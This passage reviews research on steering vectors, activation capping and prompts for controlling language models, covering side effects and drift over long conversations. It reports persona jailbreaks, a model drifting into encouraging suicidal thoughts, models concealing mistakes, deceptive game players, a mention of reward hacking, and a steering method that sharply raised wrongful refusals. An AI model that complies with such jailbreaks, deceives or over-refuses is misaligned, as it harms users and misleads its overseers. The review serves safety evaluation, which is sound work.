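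A low rate of harmful answers can also be misleading, because steering may have made the model incoherent rather than safe. With a different choice of stages, the 27B model's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.3 per cent at a strength of 1 to 37.4 per cent at 2.5, then fell to zero at 5, where only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

### Changes in how the text reads

A steered answer can be fluent but less clearly argued. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026) steered Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 or 9 billion weights on 11 sets of questions about topics such as seeking wealth or using physical force. An LLM judge listed differences between steered and unsteered answers. A person merged these into 26 qualities, and the researchers kept the 15 on which the judge agreed reasonably well with a human annotator.

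There was a significant change in 424 of 495 tests (86 per cent), each of which covered one quality on one model and one set of questions. Steered answers were more ambiguous in 94 per cent of the tests of ambiguity and more contradictory in 91 per cent of the tests of contradiction. They offered less evidence for their claims in 49 per cent of the relevant tests and more in 33 per cent. Reasoning became deeper in Qwen but shallower in the other two models.

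The increases in ambiguity and contradiction were large and consistent. Their size matters because, with up to 1,000 questions in each set, even small changes can be statistically significant. Some of the contradictions may arise because the vector pushes a model towards views it would normally reject. Perplexity, a common automatic measure of text quality based on word predictability, correlated only weakly to moderately with these changes, so a developer who checked only perplexity could miss them.

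Adarsh and colleagues then tried to reverse six of the changes with a second vector, such as one that makes text more formal. The second vector restored the original score in 78 per cent of cases. In about 93 per cent of those, the model still preferred the answer that the first vector promoted. Repetition was the hardest change to reverse, with the score restored in 48 per cent of cases.

These figures are better than an operator could expect in practice. The researchers chose only answers in which a quality had gone from absent to strong or the reverse, and they raised the strength of the second vector until the judge's score recovered. An operator would need some way to detect which answers need correcting. Of the 484 successful corrections the researchers read, 26 per cent had a defect such as repetition.

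### When steering changes less than fine-tuning

*CorrSteer* (Cho, Wu and Koshiyama, 2026) reports a case in which its own steering method had fewer side effects than fine-tuning. The method finds sparse autoencoder features that are more active when the host answers correctly, then adds the best one at each stage, at a strength equal to that feature's average activation during correct answers.

On the general-knowledge test MMLU, both methods raised a small Gemma 2 model's accuracy from 52 per cent to almost the same level.

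| | CorrSteer | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 55.5 | 55.8 |
| Wrong answers corrected | 697 | 1,616 |
| Right answers made wrong | 182 | 1,108 |
| Total changed | 879 | 2,724 |

CorrSteer achieved about the same net gain while making a sixth as many right answers wrong. This is an advantage for operators whose users rely on the model's existing answers, but it isn't visible in the accuracy figures.

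But Cho and colleagues count only right answers that became wrong on the same test as side effects, not changes in other behaviours. The advantage also disappeared on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. This version of CorrSteer lowered average accuracy there from 54 to 40 per cent, while fine-tuning lowered it to 47. CorrSteer's results on GSM8K also varied greatly between runs.

CorrSteer's safety results show why developers need to test more than one behaviour. In one run at normal strength, the method raised refusals of harmful requests from 46 to 60 per cent, but it also raised wrongly blocked requests from 2.4 to 21.9 per cent. The paper nevertheless concludes that the method doesn't cause excessive refusals.

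### What to measure before using a steering layer

Side effects vary with the vector, strength, condition and model, so developers should test the exact combination they plan to deploy. Even if the vector is unrelated to safety, the most important checks are whether the model still refuses harmful requests, including jailbreak attempts, and still answers harmless ones. Developers should also test sycophancy and moral judgement separately, because these were among the behaviours that changed most in SteeringSafety.

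Tests of ability should include problems that need several steps, and should report how many answers went from right to wrong as well as the change in accuracy. People should check a sample of the steered answers for contradictions and missing evidence. The tests must also be large enough to detect small changes. If wrongful refusals rise from 2 to 4 per cent, a test with 100 harmless requests will show only about two more refusals, which could easily be due to chance.

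The developer also needs to know whether a prompt or fine-tuning would do less damage. The study of discourse, SteeringSafety and the matrix of 67 behaviours compare steered models only with unsteered ones, so they don't answer this. Fine-tuning also has side effects. Siu and colleagues cite studies in which training on unrelated data made models less safe, and others in which RLHF made them more sycophantic. SteerScope compared all three approaches using the same side-effect metrics, and the tailored prompt mostly did best.

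Prompting a model to take more initiative would probably also make its answers longer and add more examples, so a count of changed behaviours is of little use without a comparison. The comparison is fairest when all three methods are equally effective.

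## Does control last through a long conversation?

Control often weakens within ten turns, especially when the operator's target conflicts with the model's existing tendencies. System prompts tend to lose their effect while the text stays fluent. Steering vectors last better but can make the text repetitive. There is less evidence on fine-tuning, because the studies that follow fine-tuned models over many turns test assigned personas rather than values.

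### How drift happens

Drift is a gradual move away from the character or values a model had at the start of a conversation. For example, an assistant instructed to question risky investments might do so for several turns and then start to praise them, even though the user never told it to ignore its instructions. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds when a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights talked to itself.

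A common explanation for drift is that the system prompt loses influence as it becomes a smaller share of the context. A 200-token prompt makes up half of the context when the conversation is 200 tokens long, but only 2 per cent when it reaches 10,000. A steering vector should be less affected, because the control layer usually adds it again at every token. Users may also cause drift. Training tends to make models agreeable, so a model may gradually adopt a view that a user keeps pressing.

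Most tests of control layers would miss drift because they score a single reply. *Gubernaut* used ten-turn conversations, but it tested whether calm returned after hostility, not whether a value lasted under continued pressure.

### The Assistant Axis

A model can also drift from the character its developer trained, even without a system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, January 2026) describes a search for that character in the activations of three open-weight models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters.

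The researchers had each model play 275 roles, such as lawyer, consultant, jester and ghost. Each role had five system prompts, and the model answered 240 questions under each prompt. An LLM judge removed answers in which the model hadn't taken on the role, and the researchers averaged the activations over the remaining answers to get a vector for each role. They then found the direction along which these vectors differed most. It was very similar in all three models, with bards and ghosts at one end and evaluators and consultants at the other. The models' default character was close to the consultants' end.

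The researchers defined the Assistant Axis as the average activations for default answers minus the average of the role vectors. This is the usual way to compute a steering vector, applied to a whole character instead of a single trait.

To see which conversations cause drift, researchers had other language models play users for up to 15 turns. Requests for help with coding and writing kept the tested models near their default character, as did requests for checklists, edits and technical explanations. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved all three tested models away from it, whichever of the three simulated users they talked to. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model describe its inner experience also caused drift.

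The user's latest message predicted 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in where the next answer fell on the axis, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far that answer was from the previous one. Much of the apparent accumulating drift may therefore be a response to the current message. In one conversation, a jailbreak made Qwen play a broker of illegal insider information, but a series of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its normal range. It then refused a request about a fake passport in half of the reruns. A conversation can still drift further with each turn, because the user's next message depends on the model's last answer.

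Moving away from the default character doesn't always make a model harmful. The researchers gave a model a role in one turn and made a harmful request in the next. The further the role had moved the model along the axis away from its default character, the more often it complied, but the correlation was moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the default, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

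### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues use the axis to keep the model in character. Their method, activation capping, replaces the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* · min(⟨*h*, *v*⟩ − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is the axis, scaled to length 1, ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ measures how far the activations *h* lie along it, and *τ* is a threshold. If *h* = (1, 4), *v* = (1, 0) and *τ* = 3, then ⟨*h*, *v*⟩ is 1, which is 2 below the threshold. The minimum is therefore −2, and the new activations are (1, 4) + 2 × (1, 0) = (3, 4). If *h* were (5, 4), the minimum would be 0 and the activations would not change.

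The name is slightly confusing because the formula sets a lower limit. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026), which reuses the idea, calls this operation a floor and uses "cap" for an upper limit.

Capping worked best when applied at 8 of the 64 stages in Qwen's network and 16 of the 80 in Llama's. The best threshold was close to the average for default answers, so the control layer probably also adjusts many ordinary answers slightly.

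Lu and colleagues tested capping on 1,100 prompts that combine a harmful request with a persona likely to comply. Without steering, between 65 and 89 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 per cent, which would still leave roughly 26 to 35 per cent of attacks succeeding. Scores on tests of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not drop noticeably, and some rose slightly. The researchers chose the stages and threshold using the same tests, which probably makes the result somewhat optimistic.

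This result is weak evidence about long conversations, because each test was a system prompt followed by one question. The evidence on long conversations comes from a few case studies, in which the researchers replayed the user's messages with capping switched on. In one, a distressed user became increasingly isolated, and the uncapped Llama model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. With capping, it recognised the distress and suggested contact with other people. In another, capping stopped Qwen from endorsing a user's delusions of having awakened it. These failures are serious and capping clearly improved the responses, but a replayed user can't react to the new answers, and a few chosen conversations can't show how often capping works.

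The main results compare capping only with the unsteered model, not with a prompted or fine-tuned one. A system prompt telling the model to stay professional and encourage outside help would have been an easy baseline to add. Capping preserves the character the developer trained, so it can't help an operator who wants the model to hold different values.

### When the user presses for the opposite value

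In October, Liscio, Arzberger and colleagues at Delft University of Technology tested whether an operator can choose the value and keep it in place (*Model vs. User*, 2026). They used two pairs of conflicting values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of human values: self-direction (personal autonomy) against security, and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) against power. Either value in a pair can be reasonable, so this tests control over values better than steering a model away from harm does.

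The assistants were Qwen3 14B and Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion weights. Gemma 4 31B played the user in ten scenarios, five for each pair of values, and each conversation lasted ten turns. The researchers tried four ways to steer the assistant:

- a system prompt that encourages the target value
- an adaptive prompt, in which an LLM judge checks each reply and adds a reminder when the assistant drifts, with firmer wording for larger drift
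- a steering vector, computed by subtracting averages
- an adaptive vector, which pushes less when the activations already point towards the target

If *p* measures how far the activations point towards the target, the adaptive vector's strength is

*α*′ = *α* / (1 + exp(*p*))

At *p* = 2 it uses 12 per cent of the full strength *α*, and at *p* = −2 it uses 88 per cent.

In three conditions, the researchers didn't steer the assistant, and the user pressed for one value, the other or neither. In four more, they steered the assistant toward one value while the user pressed for the same value or the opposite one. They tested four steering methods in each of those four conditions. Together with the three unsteered conditions, this makes 19 settings for every model and scenario, or 3 × 10 × 19 = 570 configurations, each run five times. The researchers didn't invent system prompts or steering vectors,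 so this is close to an independent evaluation of both.

They measured values with a linear probe that reads a score for each value from the assistant's activations after each reply. The relative alignment *A*ₜ at turn *t* is the standardised score for one value minus the score for its opposite. Two numbers summarise a conversation of *T* turns:

Temporal Effect = (*A*₁ + *A*₂ + … + *A*_T) / *T*

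Net Drift = *A*_T − *A*₁

Suppose the alignment over five turns is 2.0, 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The Temporal Effect is 0.7, which looks like success, but the Net Drift is −1.8 because most of the effect came in the first turn.

### The model's own bias usually prevailed

Without steering or user pressure, all three models favoured self-direction over security and universalism over power. When the assistant and the user had opposite targets, the Temporal Effect was toward the value the model already favoured in 39 of 48 cases, regardless of whether the assistant or the user was pushing for that value. When both had the same target, steering added little to the user's influence for Qwen and the smaller Llama model.

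Liscio and colleagues conclude that the model's bias decides which side wins. The results also fit a simpler description, in which the two pressures roughly cancel and leave the model near where it started. Part of the bias could also come from the probe. If the probe scored every conversation 0.5 points too high on self-direction, self-direction would appear both to be the model's preference and to win most contests. The count of 39 is therefore weaker evidence than it looks. A constant error like this wouldn't affect Net Drift, because it cancels when one turn's score is subtracted from another's.

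Early success often faded. In one condition, a system prompt told Qwen to favour self-direction while the user pressed for security. Alignment began at 2.10, fell to between 0.1 and 0.4 by the second turn and stayed there. The average was still positive, so this would have counted as a success if judged by the average alone. Some of the fall probably occurred because the user's pressure began after the first message, which the researchers wrote themselves before the simulated user took over. Net Drift under the same pressure was −1.18 without steering and −1.96 with the system prompt.

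The clearest test of whether steering lasts is the condition where the assistant and the user both press for the value the model doesn't favour. Each cell in the table gives Net Drift, then an LLM judge's coherence score out of 100. Positive drift means the model moved back towards the value it favours.

| Target and model | System prompt | Adaptive prompt | Steering vector | Adaptive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
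| Power, Qwen 14B | 0.41; 82.6 | 0.13; 78.4 | −0.98; 61.1 | −0.05; 78.7 |
| Power, Llama 8B | 1.15; 92.7 | 0.18; 92.9 | −0.13; 84.8 | −0.11; 93.0 |
| Power, Llama 70B | 0.94; 92.7 | 0.56; 92.9 | −0.44; 91.7 | −0.12; 92.6 |
| Security, Qwen 14B | −0.09; 78.5 | −0.39; 81.4 | −0.06; 25.0 | −0.86; 46.3 |
| Security, Llama 8B | 1.25; 92.8 | 1.04; 93.1 | −0.48; 28.5 | −0.37; 74.1 |
| Security, Llama 70B | 0.89; 92.9 | 0.92; 92.8 | −0.14; 79.3 | −0.14; 84.2 |

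With system prompts, the models moved back towards their favoured value in five of the six rows, even though the user was pushing for the same value as the prompt. They did not move back with either kind of vector. The most convincing results are for the Llama models steered towards power, where the adaptive vector held its direction and the text stayed fluent.

The results for security are harder to interpret because the vectors often made the models repeat themselves in loops. A looping model may get a steady score from the probe without holding a steady value. The adaptive vector did less damage, but it always steers less strongly than the fixed vector at the same *α*, so a weaker fixed vector might have done just as well.

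The damage depended on the direction of steering. When the user pressed for universalism, which the smaller Llama model already tended towards, the fixed vector reduced coherence to 24.5. When the target was power, coherence was 84.8. A vector that tests as safe in one direction may therefore be less safe in the other.

### How far to trust the value probe

The probe had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.84, so it ranks a text that expresses a value above one that doesn't about five times in six. Its errors may also be systematic, and repeated runs can't fix that. Liscio and colleagues trained the probe on separate, labelled texts and then used it on long conversations, without checking the results against human judgements. The probe reads the last token of a conversation that includes the user's messages, so its score may partly reflect the values the user has been talking about, which could exaggerate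 the user's influence on the assistant. The alignment score is a difference, so a fall could mean that the assistant expressed more concern for security, less for self-direction, or both.

Human ratings of a sample of replies would help settle these questions. Without them, the study is good evidence that the effects of steering change from turn to turn, but weaker evidence about which values the assistants expressed to the user.

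### Do reminders work better when they adapt?

In the Delft study, adaptive prompts reduced the return towards universalism in all three models but made little difference for security in the Llama models. A larger experiment, *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the content of a reminder matters more than its timing. Four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, played a student with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. Four LLM judges rated the student's symptoms every four turns on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

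Without reminders, the average score fell from 27.5 to 7.6, so the persona had mostly disappeared by the end. The table shows how much each kind of reminder slowed the decline after the second rating, when the reminders could begin.

| Reminder | Fixed schedule | Only after measured drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22% | 27% |
| The whole persona description again | 35% | 38% |
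| An instruction about the behaviours that had drifted | not tested | 87% |

Waiting for drift before giving a reminder had no clear overall benefit and didn't reduce the number of reminders. The two standard reminders typically appeared four or five times in their adaptive versions, compared with three on the fixed schedule.

The 87 per cent figure probably overstates the advantage of specific instructions. The model that wrote them received the judges' ratings for each of the 18 symptoms, and the same judges then used those symptoms to measure success. The instructions could therefore target exactly the behaviours that would restore the student's score. A separate measure, or human judges, would show whether the whole character had recovered.

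The reminders' effects were also brief. With the two standard reminders on a fixed schedule, scores fell by about 5 points between ratings when there was no reminder and hardly changed when there was one. Each rating covered two of the student's replies, and each reminder applied to only one, so half of the text rated after a reminder was written under its direct influence.

Some reminders may work for reasons unrelated to their content. In the middle of long coding sessions, *ContextEcho* (2026) inserted a short exchange that reminded the model of its identity and demonstrated a required format. This exchange raised compliance with other strict formats by 8.1 percentage points, but one with the same structure that didn't mention identity worked just as well.

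### Steering only the tokens that need it

A layer can also correct drift one token at a time. In April, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, proposed two such methods. Both use a direction *v* of length 1 that separates honest answers from dishonest ones, and a boundary *m* between the two groups. For each token, the layer measures the projection *ρ* = ⟨*h*, *v*⟩. If *ρ* is at or above *m*, it leaves the token alone. Otherwise it applies one of these corrections:

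steer to target: *h* + (*s* − *ρ*) *v*

steer to mirror: *h* + 2*α*(*m* − *ρ*) *v*

The target *s* is a typical value for honest answers or somewhat beyond it. Suppose *m* is 0, *s* is 2 and *α* is 1. The first method moves a token at −1 to 2, and the second reflects it to 1. A token just short of the boundary, at −0.1, still moves to 2 under the first method but only to 0.1 under the second. Activation capping is similar to the first method but moves activations only as far as the threshold.

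Herbster and colleagues tested these methods on a Llama model with 70 billion weights and a Qwen model with 27 billion. System prompts told the models to conceal a mistake or dismiss a user's feelings. On single replies from Llama, the two methods and an ordinary fixed vector raised honesty to about 62 to 77 out of 100, and compassion to 71 to 78. The fixed vector damaged general abilities most and the mirror method least. The target method also reduced Llama's abilities when steering for honesty, because neutral text often fell near or below the boundary and the layer steered it unnecessarily.

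They then ran longer conversations. In 20, a simulated user questioned the assistant about a concealed failure for five turns. In another 40, a distressed user sought support for ten turns. All three methods restored the intended behaviour throughout. Coherence declined over the ten turns with the fixed vector, but not with the two selective methods. The fixed vector also caused the most repetition, and the mirror method the least.

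These results are much better than the Delft results for vectors, perhaps because the targets were easier. Developers train models to be honest and compassionate, so the layer was helping the model return to its usual behaviour. In the Delft study, the worst reversions came when the target opposed the model's bias. The simulated users here also wanted honest answers or support, so they weren't trying to move the model away from the target. The studies also used different directions, tasks and strengths, which could explain part of the gap.

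The same honesty vector worked in settings without a bad system prompt. In a version of the social deduction game Among Us, steering the two impostors towards honesty raised the other players' win rate from 49 per cent to 95 with the target method and 80 with the mirror method. The game result is good evidence that the vector affects behaviour over many turns. The vector also raised the score of a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice on a standard honesty test, from 46.2 per cent to 79.4 with the target method and 74.6 with the mirror method.

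Herbster and colleagues use the model's behaviour under a good system prompt as a reference, but they don't test whether an honesty reminder or fine-tuning could resist the bad prompt as well as their methods do. They also developed the methods they tested, and they scored honesty and compassion with a single LLM judge.

### Does fine-tuning last longer?

The best evidence on whether the effects of fine-tuning last over many turns comes from research on personas. In *Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to play patients, students and conversation partners. They used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, to reward lines that a judge found consistent with the persona in the prompt. The table shows the share of consistent lines for simulated mental health patients, by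 conversation length.

| Method | 10 lines | 20 lines | 40 lines | 60 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| KTO, a form of preference training | 0.58 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| PPO | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

PPO kept the persona much more consistent, but the other two kinds of fine-tuning did worse than the prompt alone, so training doesn't automatically prevent drift. In open-ended conversation, consistency stayed above 0.94 for all the fine-tuned versions, and the prompted model became more consistent as conversations grew longer. The test used only about ten conversations for each length, and PPO had been trained on the same measure used in the test. Because the prompt still supplied the persona, the training taught the model to keep to its prompt, not to hold a value without one.

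In *Point of Order* (Merrill and Srivastava, 2025), models simulated long public meetings, and a classifier tried to identify which official each line imitated. The classifier's accuracy changed from the start to the end of a meeting by an average of 0.080 for fine-tuned models and 0.128 for prompted ones. The fine-tuned models were steadier in 12 of 18 comparisons, which could easily be chance. The fine-tuned gpt-oss model changed more than the prompted one on another measure, whether a line could plausibly come from the intended speaker.

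*Toward Robust Personalized Alignment for LLMs* (2026) also gives reason to doubt that ordinary fine-tuning is enough. Its method, which records the user's persona and revises the record during the conversation, produced better-matched replies than supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, come closer to comparing fine-tuned values with control layers. They trained three small models to adopt 11 characters, including one devoted to human flourishing and one with a deep love for all living beings. When users told the models to stop role-playing, the fine-tuned versions kept their characters best on average. System prompts often failed, while steering vectors worked well on Llama and Gemma but poorly on Qwen. An LLM judge found the fine-tuned models' answers more coherent than those of the steered models in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons.

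That test used single replies. In the only test with an earlier turn, the original model wrote the first answer and a fine-tuned model wrote the second, and the researchers compared two stages of their own training. The result shows that a trained character can return after one out-of-character reply, but not that it lasts for ten turns or outlasts the effect of a steering vector. A direct test would be to fine-tune a model, for example to favour security, and run it through the Delft conversations alongside the prompts and vectors.
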